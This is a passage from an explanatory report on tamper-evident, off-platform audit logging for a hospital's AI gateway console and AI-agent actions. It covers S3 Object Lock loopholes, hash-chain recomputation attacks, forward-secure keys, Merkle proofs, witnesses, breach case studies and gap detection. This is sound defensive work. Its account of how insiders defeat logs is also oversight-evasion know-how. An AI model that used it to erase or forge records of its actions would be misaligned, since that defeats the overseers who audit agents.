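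The Conjur flaws were easier for an outsider to use. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warned that an attacker could combine them to run code without a password. CyberArk's *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, published in July 2025, says the company knew of no attacks using them. The Hacker News' *CyberArk and HashiCorp Flaws Enable Remote Vault Takeover Without Credentials* lists versions that fix all the flaws: 1.20.2 for the free edition of Vault, 1.22.1 for the open-source Conjur, and 13.5.1 and 13.6.1 for CyberArk's commercial product.

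Cyata sells identity security and has a reason to make vaults sound fragile, but both suppliers accepted its findings and issued fixes. Its tests also suggest that an intruder who controlled the server could make everything in Vault permanently unreadable by deleting one file. In the paid edition, the intruder could keep their requests out of Vault's audit log by misusing the feature that requires several people to approve a request.

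A vault is still a better place to keep keys than the hospital's gateway. The gateway has to serve hundreds of staff and pass their text to outside companies, while the vault needs to serve only a few machines and can sit on a closed part of the network. The hospital should back up the vault and have the security team run it. If the four console administrators also ran the vault, they could rewrite its rules and read every key.

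### The BeyondTrust break-in

In December 2024, intruders reached computers at the US Treasury through BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling privileged access. The Treasury used its Remote Support service, which lets technicians work on employees' computers from a distance. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes the company's investigation, which found that the intruders used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to enter one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. There they obtained a key that worked in a separate Amazon account, which ran Remote Support. They used the key to reset passwords in the service and gained access to 17 customers.

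BeyondTrust noticed the problem on 5 December and, according to Fortune (2025), told the U.S. Treasury on 8 December. Two people familiar with the attack told Fortune that the intruders seemed to have taken whatever was on the hard drives they could reach. In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker it linked to both the break-in and China's Ministry of State Security.

Help Net Security attributes the Treasury breach to CVE-2024-12356, a flaw in Remote Support that BeyondTrust found during its investigation. BeyondTrust attributes the breach to a flaw in another company's software. It had better access to the evidence, but also an interest in placing the blame elsewhere. Both flaws may have played a part.

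BeyondTrust had separated its two cloud accounts, but a key stored in one gave access to the other. Making the key expire sooner might have helped if the intruders had copied it and left, but would have done little if they could return for a new one. The published findings do not show which happened. The Treasury could not have rotated the key or put it in its own vault, because the key belonged to BeyondTrust, its supplier. The hospital should therefore ask the companies that run its console or its vault which of their credentials can reset a hospital password, and who would tell the hospital if somebody used one.

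## What makes a log hard to change without being noticed?

An append-only credential protects the hospital's log only until somebody steals or misuses one with more permissions. Two other protections can still work after that. Write-once storage prevents a record from being overwritten or deleted until its retention period ends. Cryptographic methods make a log tamper-evident, so a reader can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it. Suppliers call both kinds of log "immutable", and some use the word for logs with neither protection.

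### What "immutable" can mean

The weakest protection is a rule in the software that forbids changes, as with PayPal's activity record. Anyone with direct access to the database can get around such a rule.

A stronger claim is that particular people cannot change the log. This means little unless the supplier says which people and for how long. For example, the hospital's console administrators might be unable to change a log that the owner of the cloud account could delete in a minute.

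*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tamper-proof systems, which prevent changes and usually need special hardware, from tamper-evident ones, which reveal changes afterwards. An intruder can still wipe a tamper-evident log. The log's operator would then know that evidence had been lost, but not what it was.

Somebody also has to check the records for changes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) wrote in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." The hospital therefore needs storage that keeps the records, a method of checking them, and a person to do the checking.

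### Write-once storage

Amazon's S3 file storage has a write-once feature called Object Lock. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a customer sets a date on a stored file, and S3 blocks any attempt to delete or overwrite the file until then. Users with permission to set retention can move the date later. Whether anyone can move it earlier depends on which of two modes the customer chose.

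In S3 Object Lock's governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten a file's retention period or delete the file. Their request must include an explicit override of the lock, but the S3 web console adds this by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked log there without any extra step.

In compliance mode, nobody in the account, including the root user (the login with full control), can delete the file, shorten its retention period or change the mode. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole AWS account, so the people the log is meant to restrain shouldn't be able to delete the account.

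Even in compliance mode, Object Lock protects only a particular version of a file. Someone can still upload a new version under the same name. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because S3 adds a "delete marker" as the file's current version. The locked version remains in both cases, but a search of current versions only will return the forged file or nothing. An investigator looking for the hospital's 02:10 entry should therefore list every version.

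The retention period has a similar weakness. A customer can set a default period for a whole bucket (S3's term for a storage container), but a period set on an individual file overrides the default. If the console's writing credential included permission to set retention, an intruder could lock the night's log for only one day and then delete it. The hospital should leave that permission out of the credential and add a bucket policy that enforces a minimum period.

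S3 also offers legal holds, which have no end date. A hold is useful for keeping records past their normal retention date during an investigation, but any user with the right permission can remove it, so it is weak protection against a dishonest administrator.

Compliance mode also preserves mistakes. If the log pipeline stores an unmasked discharge letter under a seven-year lock, the hospital cannot delete it for seven years. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first.

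A lock takes effect when the file arrives. If the gateway uploads its log once an hour, someone who controls the gateway has up to an hour to edit an entry. An auditor can also use hashes to check whether an exported copy matches the original, which a lock doesn't show.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. A hash chain computes a value for each record from that record and the value before it:

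hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is record i, the sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy version of the chain shows the arithmetic, though it would be useless in practice because anyone could find a different record that gives the same result. Let a number stand for each record. The chain starts at zero, and each new value is the last three digits of the sum of the record's number and 37 times the previous value. Suppose administrator A later edits the second record to name a colleague.

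| Record | Number | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:55, A logs in | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 02:10, A switches the filter off | 45, edited to 52 | 489 | 496 |
| 02:25, an operator issues a key | 23 | 116 | 375 |
| 02:40, A switches the filter on | 46 | 338 | 921 |
| 02:50, A logs out | 30 | 536 | 107 |

If A changes only the record, a checker computes 496, which doesn't match the 489 stored beside the record. If A also replaces the 489, the mismatch moves to the 02:25 record. To hide the edit, A has to recompute every value from the changed record to the end of the log.

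That takes a computer almost no time and requires no secret. The altered log then ends in 107 and passes every internal check. Only someone who had kept the original final value, 536, could tell that the log had been changed. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If A deletes the last two, the remaining values are 012, 489 and 116, which still form a valid chain.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness in a logging system for AI agents by tampering with a 10,000-record log at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the positions but missed them at the last record, because no later record could expose the change. It also missed all ten forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then differ. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later hashes, which would have hidden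 the edits and deletions at every position.

Legitimate processing can also break a hash chain. If the log pipeline masks patients' names after the console has hashed a record, the masked record will fail the check, so the hospital should mask names before records are hashed.

### Keys that change after every record

A log is harder to forge if its check values depend on a secret. A message authentication code is a short tag calculated from a record and a secret key, and nobody can produce a valid tag without the key. But the machine that writes the log has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine could use the key to forge the entire log.

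In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key after each record, as did Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey soon afterwards. The machine computes the new key from the old one with a function that nobody can run backwards, Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ), and then erases the old one. An intruder who arrives just before record 1,000 finds K₁₀₀₀ and can calculate every later key, but can't recover K₉₉₉ or any earlier key. An auditor who has kept K₁ can calculate all the keys and check the whole log.

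Crosby and Wallach point out that this design assumes the machine can be trusted until the break-in. That assumption fits an outside intruder better than a dishonest insider. A hospital operator who controls the server could copy the current key at 02:00, switch off the filter at 02:10 and, the next day, rewrite every entry made after 02:00. Anyone who holds K₁, including the auditor, could forge the log from the start.

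Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a recent version of the idea. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, on Linux machines. A break-in usually generates some of these records, but many loggers queue them for later processing, so an attacker who gains full control quickly can edit them in the queue. Nitro calculates the tag inside the core of the operating system as each event happens and replaces the key straight away.

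It keeps one running tag for many records:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ G(Kᵢ, mᵢ)

The function G calculates a tag for one record, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. An auditor recalculates these saved tags and finds the last one that matches, which shows that every record up to that point is genuine.

KennyLoggings, an older system, stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete the latest records and put back an earlier tag that matched what remained. Nitro prevents this by encrypting each saved tag with a value that it then erases, so an intruder who arrives later can't recover the tag.

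Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on a machine with 36 processor cores. Nitro, a tamper-evident logging system, lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while the earlier tamper-evident system QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better in everyday software. The team also added Nitro's cryptography to a fast existing logger without redesigning the rest of it, and that logger's data loss rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. An organisation that adds tamper evidence to an old log pipeline should therefore measure how much data the pipeline loses.

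In 20 runs of each of two simulated attacks, Nitro detected every alteration and correctly identified the untouched records. It can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and it doesn't protect records written after the intruder gains full control. The design also seems to have a side effect that Zhao and colleagues don't discuss. If the machine tags a record and then drops it because it is overloaded, the check should fail just as it would after a deletion, so an investigator could mistake the loss for tampering.

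At the hospital, Nitro would show that a program had started or opened a file on the gateway's server, but not that someone had switched off a filter, so it could supplement the console's audit log but not replace it.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single record in a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to work through every later record to reach the final value. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains it using an example with four records. A computer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, called the root, remains. Any change to a record changes the root.

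Suppose the 02:10 entry is the third of four. The hospital can prove that it's in the log with an inclusion proof. It gives the auditor the entry, the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the 02:10 entry, combines the result with the hash of the fourth, combines that with the combined hash of the first two, and compares the final hash with the root.

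Doubling the number of records in the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof, while a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures.

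An inclusion proof also protects privacy, because the auditor sees only one entry and a few hashes. If an entry is short and predictable, though, someone could guess the text and test the guess against its hash. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

The other useful proof is a consistency proof, which shows that a longer log still begins with the whole of a shorter one. Say the auditor kept the root R₄ when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The new root is

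R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ Q)

where Q is the root of records five to eight. The hospital sends Q, and the auditor checks that the formula gives the new root. If somebody had changed, removed or reordered any of the first four records, the hospital couldn't find a Q that worked. Other sizes need more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of 1,048,576 records.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on both proofs. RFC 9162, published in 2021, specifies its second version.

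Deletion is awkward for all these designs because a missing record looks like tampering, but a hospital can't keep patient data for ever. Crosby and Wallach extended their tree so that a server can delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted no others. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content and stores it separately, keeping only its hash in the chain. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting a single event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the key for its whole batch can derive the event's key again.

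### Checkpoints, witnesses and two histories

All these proofs depend on a root that an administrator can't replace. A checkpoint is a signed summary that fixes the whole content of a log at one moment. It needs little more than the number of records, the root and a signature, so an auditor could keep years of checkpoints in a small file.

The interval between checkpoints determines how long a forger has to alter a new entry. If the hospital's auditor collects a checkpoint every midnight, an administrator who controls the log has almost 22 hours to rewrite the 02:10 entry. If the auditor collects one every ten minutes, the administrator has at most ten minutes.

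A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, showing the hospital's auditor one that includes the 02:10 change and the regulator one that omits it. Each log grows normally and passes every consistency proof, so the auditor and regulator can detect the deception only by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of records but different roots would be strong evidence against the operator.

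Crosby and Wallach suggested that readers could pass checkpoints to one another through a gossip protocol. Eleven years later, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues found in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that few such protocols existed and none was suited to near-term use. The protocols also assumed a worldwide set of auditors whom users had to trust blindly.

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's checkpoints. It remembers the last checkpoint it signed, asks for a consistency proof, and refuses to sign if the new log contradicts the old one. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures, so they don't need to find each other to compare checkpoints.

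How many are enough? Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. Two conflicting histories need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness won't do. For five witnesses, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed to support two histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
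| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

If readers require only two signatures, the operator can show one history to two honest witnesses and a different history to two others, deceiving readers without corrupting any witness. Requiring all five signatures gives the strongest protection, but then a single failed server stops new checkpoints. Four is a reasonable choice for the hospital.

The witnesses see only hashes and record counts, so a neighbouring hospital, an insurer or an outside auditor could serve as a witness without access to patient data. The witnesses must be independent in practice, because five that run in the same cloud account offer little more protection than one.

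### Two systems for recording AI agents

Two systems published in September 2026 combine these methods for AI agents. Agent Flight Recorder writes an entry for each action an agent takes, including what the model proposed, which rule checked it, who approved it and what happened. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, usually 100 entries. It then combines the batch's root with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain and that is very hard to rewrite.

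Each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. With all its layers in place, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the tests. Most of the test data was synthetic, and the overhead measurements on real agents covered only 38 events.

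The cost of publishing depends heavily on the network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. If the hospital's gateway handled 5,000 requests a day, it would publish 50 batches a day, costing about $42 a year on the cheaper network and $126,000 a year on Ethereum.

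Smaller batches leave a forger less time, but batches of ten would cost ten times as much. Counting events is also a poor way to time publication for an audit log, so the hospital should publish at fixed intervals instead. If its administrators made 20 settings changes a day, a batch of 100 would take five days to fill, and an entry from the first day would have no outside protection until then.

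*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs the record of one agent's run into a "capsule". The system signs the capsule, gets a timestamp from an outside authority and enters the capsule in a Merkle log. Witnesses can countersign the log's checkpoints. The system can also keep capsules in write-once storage, including S3 in compliance mode.

NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp. These were selected examples from the software's own test suite, so they are weak evidence of how well it would detect tampering by an inventive attacker. Capsules averaged 76 kilobytes. When 314 machines sent capsules to one server, it accepted only about 60 a second, and the slowest 1% of uploads took nearly 27 seconds or more. But the server stored all 41,774 capsules it accepted. Seyedkazemi Ardebili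 doesn't report how long sealing takes or any test of the witnesses.

Someone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false capsule, and no later check on the capsule will reveal it. Every method described here protects a record from the moment of sealing but can't show that the record was true or complete when the system wrote it.

Missing records can escape notice as easily as false ones. An early version of NovaFabric seemed to be working but lost every record of network calls, file changes and human approvals. Valid seals on the capsules that held its remaining records would have proved only that nobody had altered those records. After repairs, the capsules contained on average 65% of the types of record that the test scenarios called for, partly because NovaFabric can't yet capture some types.

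### Public blockchains or witnesses?

Both are meant to stop an operator from showing different histories to different readers. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways to fix a log's content in place and argue that only a public blockchain works for parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This could matter if the hospital's agent gave a task to a supplier's agent and the two organisations later disagreed about who had authorised it.

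But their comparison leaves out the strongest competitor, a public log with witnesses. It assumes that readers trust a public log's operator, and witnesses reduce the need for that trust. They also built and tested only the blockchain version, as they acknowledge.

Even with a blockchain, a reader must learn from a reliable source which blockchain identity belongs to the hospital. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could publish two histories under two identities and show them to different readers. The blockchain also holds only the batch values, so to check an entry, a reader needs the entry and its proof from the hospital, which could lose or withhold them.

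Witnesses catch contradictions earlier, because they ask for a consistency proof before they sign. Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain program stores the values it receives without checking them, so contradictions go unnoticed unless a later reader checks. But witnesses can collude or close down, while a large public blockchain will probably outlast the hospital's supplier.

Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves recommend simpler tools for many cases. They say a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an agreed public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two organisations that share an auditor. The hospital can predict most of the parties who might dispute its log, such as its regulator, insurer and suppliers, and can agree on witnesses with them beforehand. A patient who sues won't have agreed to those witnesses, but may find a regulator's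 countersignature easier to accept than a blockchain entry that needs an expert to explain it.

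## Where should the log be kept, and how can gaps in it be found?

Hash chains and witnesses can reveal that someone has wiped the hospital's log, but they can't bring the records back. To recover them, the hospital needs an off-platform log, a copy of the audit log kept where the console's administrators can't change or delete it. It also needs ways to check that the copy is complete, because some records may never reach it.

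### Who has power over the copy?

A copy of the log is off-platform only if the accounts that can delete the original can't also delete the copy, however far away it is kept. Suppose the hospital copies its log every minute to a data centre in another country. The copy would survive a fire in the first building, but if one administrator account can delete files in both places, anyone who steals its password can destroy both logs. A server in the next room would be safer against that theft if the security team ran it with separate logins.

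To test a proposed location, the hospital can list everyone who could destroy the copy. The list should include anyone who can delete files, shorten the retention period, reset the passwords of people who can do either, or close the account that holds the storage. If a console administrator is on the list, the copy isn't off-platform.

The table compares four arrangements. It assumes that console administrators have no role in the separate accounts and can't close them from a parent account.

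| Where the copy is | Dishonest console administrator | Takeover of the console's cloud account | Takeover of the staff login system | Cloud provider closes the hospital's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another region, same account | Can be lost | Can be lost | Can be lost | Can be lost |
| Separate account, same login system | Survives | Survives | Can be lost | Can be lost |
| Separate account and separate login system | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can be lost |
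| Separate organisation with its own logins and another cloud provider | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Keeping the log with a separate organisation gives this protection only if its logins are also separate from the hospital's. Many log services let customers sign in through the customer's own staff login system, so an intruder who took over the hospital's system could sign in as the hospital's log custodian. Using an outside organisation also adds risks, such as dishonest staff or bankruptcy.

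Connections between systems can undo the separation. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that in two cases it investigated, attackers took over the accounts that linked a backup service to the servers it protected, then used them to destroy the backups. Mandiant also warns that a connection meant only for reading logs may have permission to delete the storage. It recommends a login system for infrastructure that is independent of the one for ordinary staff. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's log store.

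Government agencies give similar advice. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, recommends storing logs on a separate or segmented network, backing them up, and letting only people with a justified need change or delete them. The *Stakeholder kit* (2026) from the Australian Signals Directorate, which the centre is part of, also recommends write-once storage. But a separate network wouldn't help the hospital much if the same four people administered it.

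### How often are logs missing after an attack?

Investigators of break-ins often lack the logs they need. *It takes two* (2025), a study by the security company Sophos, covers 413 selected cases that its teams handled in 2024, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Logs were missing in 47% of cases. The investigators couldn't get the logs in 20%, attackers had cleared them in 17%, and the organisation hadn't kept them long enough in 7%. These three figures appear to be shares of all cases, since they add up to nearly 47%.

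An outside copy could have helped where attackers cleared the logs, and longer retention could have helped with the 7%. Neither would help where nobody had recorded the events, which may explain some of the 20%.

Logs were missing in 66% of cases where the victim had no monitoring contract with Sophos, compared with 39% where Sophos was already monitoring. Sophos sells that monitoring, and customers who pay for it may be more careful in other ways. Organisations that have lost their logs may also be more likely to call in outside investigators, which would push up the 66%.

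An older Sophos study covered 232 cases, all from its incident-response team. According to BQ Prime's *Cybercriminals Disabled Or Wiped Out Telemetry Logs In 82% Of Attacks*, logs were missing in nearly 42% of them, and attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases. That share is twice the 17% for 2024, but the difference doesn't show that wiping has become rarer, because the older figure also includes logs that attackers switched off and the 2024 figure includes monitored customers.

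Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. It gives no exact share for missing logs this time, but ranks the problem between two others that affected 59% and 29% of cases. Retention problems doubled, largely because some firewalls by default keep logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours.

Mandiant's investigations suggest that much longer retention periods can also be too short. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, describes intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM and went undetected for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly kept logs for 90 days. In the *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), investigators couldn't determine how the intruder got in for 34% of intrusions in 2024, which Mandiant considers a sign of possible gaps in logging and detection.

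The next table sets some retention periods against the time that intruders went undetected.

| How long the logs last | Where this period occurs | Intrusions that lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Default on some firewalls (Sophos) | Median of 3 days in Sophos's latest cases |
| 7 days | Default on other firewalls (Sophos) | Median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases |
| 90 days | Common practice (Mandiant) | Median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases |
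| 360 days | Some organisations (Mandiant) | Average of 393 days in BRICKSTORM cases |

ASD's ACSC notes that it can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. The hospital could keep its record of settings changes, which takes up little space, for at least that long, or longer if the law requires it.

These figures describe company networks in general rather than AI consoles, and they come mainly from attacks by outsiders. They suggest that an intruder on the hospital's console would probably at least consider wiping the log, but they are weak evidence of what a dishonest administrator would do. Mandiant found that one group, which it suspects works for a state, selectively removed its traces from login records and audit logs on Linux servers. It advises organisations to send logs to a central store immediately, so that the evidence survives even if an intruder controls the machine that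 produced it.

### Following one event to the outside store

Suppose the hospital's security team runs an outside store with its own login system. The entry for 02:10 could reach it like this:

1. An administrator switches off the patient-name filter. The console writes a record with the time, the account, the old and new settings, and the next number in its sequence, 48,213. It saves the record in a buffer, a waiting area on its own disk.
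2. A forwarding program sends the record to the store over an encrypted connection, using the console's append-only credential.
3. The store puts the record in write-once storage, adds the time of arrival and sends back a signed receipt with the record's number and hash.
4. The forwarding program deletes the record from the buffer once the receipt arrives. If no receipt comes, it sends the record again, and the store discards any duplicate.
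5. If the store hears nothing from the console for 90 seconds, it alerts the security team by a route that doesn't pass through the console.

Log records travel only one way here, but receipts come back. Some high-security sites use hardware that physically prevents any return traffic. This hardware gives an intruder on the console less to attack, but it also blocks receipts, so the sender has no way to confirm that a record arrived.

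A record's arrival time is a check on the console's clock. If a record dated 02:10 arrives at 03:30, either it was held in the buffer or somebody wrote it later. ASD's ACSC recommends using one trustworthy time source and the same date format on every system, preferably in Coordinated Universal Time, which has no daylight saving.

Until a record reaches the store, the console's buffer may hold the only copy. A gateway that produces 50 events a second and sends them once a minute can have 50 × 60 = 3,000 unsent events in its buffer. Someone who controls the server could alter or delete all of them, and a disk failure could destroy them. Sending every five seconds would cut the number to 250.

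The hospital's gateway handles about 5,000 requests a day, so a one-minute buffer would usually hold only three or four records. Even a buffer this small is a risk, because an administrator who wants to hide one change needs to remove only one record and can choose when to make the change.

The administrator could also stop the forwarding program at 02:09. Every later record would stay in the buffer until somebody restarted the program, and on the busy gateway 180,000 records would build up in an hour. With the 90-second alarm, the security team would know by 02:11 that something was wrong, but they wouldn't know whether a fault or a person had caused it.

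For the most sensitive changes, the console could wait for the store's receipt before it applies the new setting. PayPal's system already writes a policy change and its record together or not at all, and waiting for the receipt would extend that rule to the outside copy. If the store were down, nobody could switch off a filter except through an emergency procedure, but the discharge letters would continue because ordinary requests wouldn't have to wait. Someone who controls the server could still rewrite the console's software to skip the receipt.

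### How can the hospital find missing records?

*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, follow-up guidance from May 2025, advises organisations to check regularly that their most important log sources are working. (SIEM, or security information and event management, is the type of monitoring platform that Splunk sells.) For the hospital, this means looking for records that should have arrived but didn't.

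Sequence numbers are the simplest way to find gaps. If the store has records 48,212 and 48,214 but not 48,213, one is missing. Each server needs its own series, because two servers sharing one could give different records the same number. Some databases also skip numbers when an operation fails, so the console should report those skips to prevent false alarms.

Numbering has two weaknesses. If the console never creates a record, no number is skipped, so there is no gap to find. Someone who controls the server can also delete a record from the buffer and renumber the ones after it.

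If the most recent record disappears, the loss won't show until a later one arrives. To reveal it sooner, the console can send a heartbeat, a short message containing the latest sequence number, at fixed intervals. The heartbeat should travel through the same pipeline as the log. During Microsoft's 2024 log loss, only the uploading failed, so a heartbeat from the services themselves would have looked normal.

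A console that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds sends 2,880 a day. If the network loses one in 1,000 at random, an alarm that goes off after a single miss would give about three false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it. If the alarm waits for three misses in a row, random losses would almost never set it off, but it would have a 90-second delay. There would still be some false alarms, because real network faults tend to last longer than a single message.

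The hospital can also compare the gateway's log with records that other parties keep. The table shows how a day's request counts might differ.

| Application's count | Gateway's log | Provider's count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 988 | 1,000 | The gateway's log is missing 12 requests |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,012 | The gateway repeated some requests, or someone used the provider key without going through the gateway |
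| 1,000 | 1,000 | 985 | The gateway blocked 15 requests or answered them from saved responses, and its log should show which |

Even if the totals match, errors may have cancelled out. If each application gives every request an identifier and the gateway passes it on, the hospital can match requests one by one. It should do this at least every few weeks, because some provider logs, including OpenAI's compliance log, cover only a short period.

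Settings changes need a different comparison because the model provider has no record of them. A program outside the console could read its settings every five minutes and check that a log entry explains each change. The filter was off for half an hour, so about six readings would find it off. If the log had no entry for 02:10, the security team would know that a record was missing.

An intruder who controls the console could make it report false settings, so the team should also test what the filter does. The team could send a letter about an invented patient through the gateway to a test model that it runs, and check whether the patient's name reaches the model. The letter should look ordinary, because an intruder who recognised the test could leave the filter on for that one request.

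Planted test events also measure how much the log loses. The security team makes harmless requests or changes at known times and checks that each one reaches the store. Datadog Security Labs found the gaps in Copilot Studio's log in much this way. If the pipeline loses a share p of events at random, the chance that at least one of n test events goes missing is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of events are lost, the chance that at least one of 300 test events goes missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At one test every ten minutes, this takes 50 hours. If only 0.1% are lost, 300 tests have a 26% chance of revealing it, and the team would need about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. A loss of 0.1% may still matter, since a gateway with 50 events a second would lose 4,320 records a day.

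The formula assumes random loss, but many real losses follow a pattern. A complete outage is easier to catch than the formula implies, because half an hour without logging would leave three tests in a row unrecorded. A fault that affects one type of event, as in Copilot Studio, is harder to catch. The hospital should therefore test each type of change separately, and repeat the tests in case a repaired gap reopens.

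The tests can miss selective deletion. If an administrator removes only the 02:10 entry, every test event stays in the log, and 300 successful tests would be falsely reassuring. To catch this, the hospital needs evidence the administrator can't edit, such as the outside program's readings of the settings, the applications' own records or a recording of the administrator's session. To hide the change, the administrator would have to tamper with all of these sources or get help from the people who run them.

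### Storage, privacy and erasure

An outside log costs less to store than many organisations might expect. If each record takes up one kilobyte, a gateway that handles 50 events a second produces about 1.6 terabytes a year. If the log also includes the full text of prompts and responses, at an assumed 20 kilobytes per event, the total rises to about 32 terabytes. The hospital's 5,000 requests a day would need about 37 gigabytes a year, even with the full text.

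Logs cost more to keep in "hot" storage, which investigators can search at once, than in slower "cold" storage, so ASD's ACSC suggests dividing them between the two. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the US government's budget office, tells federal agencies to maintain enough of both.

CISA advises against keeping the only lasting copy of a log in the monitoring platform, in an August 2026 design guide summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). The platform becomes expensive as the volume grows, and its processing may remove details that investigators need later. The hospital could instead save each original record in cheap storage and send a shorter version to the platform. CISA also warns that a central store can be worse than several well-run separate ones if it delays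 records, strips out their context or becomes a single point of failure.

Privacy is a bigger problem for a hospital. If the log includes full prompts, the outside store will accumulate a copy of every referral and discharge letter, and an intruder could steal them there without touching the console. ASD's ACSC warns that central monitoring platforms attract attackers because they hold so much information.

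The hospital could reduce this risk by sending only settings changes, request details and a hash of each text to the long-term store. It could keep the encrypted text in a separate store for a few months. After that, an investigator could still find out who switched off the filter and how many letters went through, but would need the wards' own copies to see which ones contained names. The hashes would help confirm that a ward's copy matched the text the gateway recorded. Each hash should include a secret random value to prevent anyone from guessing the text from its hash.

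Undeletable records can also conflict with a patient's rights. EU data protection law lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. The hospital can't delete a letter that it has locked in write-once storage. It can instead use Agent Flight Recorder's method of encrypting each text with a separate key, keeping the keys elsewhere, and destroying a text's key when that text has to be erased.

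Destroying the key only partly solves the problem. The hospital has to destroy every copy, including those in backups, and it can't recall text that someone has already decrypted and saved. It also needs an index linking patients to keys, which is itself personal data. A name typed into an unencrypted field, such as the justification for a settings change, would remain readable. The hospital should also ask its data protection authority whether destroying a key counts as erasure in its case.

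Write-once storage was meant to stop administrators from destroying evidence, but an administrator who can destroy a record's key can still make that record unreadable. The hospital should therefore require two people to approve each key's destruction, and should log each one. It should also leave the records of settings changes out of the scheme, since they identify staff but rarely need to mention patients. Erasing a patient's letter would then leave the 02:10 entry intact.

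### Should the supplier hold the log?

Many organisations let the company that supplies their console keep the audit log as well. This is often the default when the supplier runs the software for its customers, and ASD's ACSC notes that the supplier then carries much of the responsibility for logging. But the hospital would still need the records after an incident. According to OMB, US federal agencies' logging duties likewise cover systems that other companies run for them.

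Keeping the log with the supplier has advantages. The hospital's administrators usually can't get into the supplier's database, and the supplier has no stake in a dispute between two hospital employees. The supplier may also have staff on duty at night, which a clinic with one IT employee can't provide. But these advantages depend on the settings. If a hospital administrator can shorten the retention period from the console, the log isn't off-platform, even though another company stores it.

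The supplier is a poor choice to be the log's only keeper when its own software may be at fault. Microsoft fixed the gap in its Copilot log and did not plan to tell customers about it. A break-in at the supplier could also expose both the console and its log. The hospital might also lose access to old records when its contract ends.

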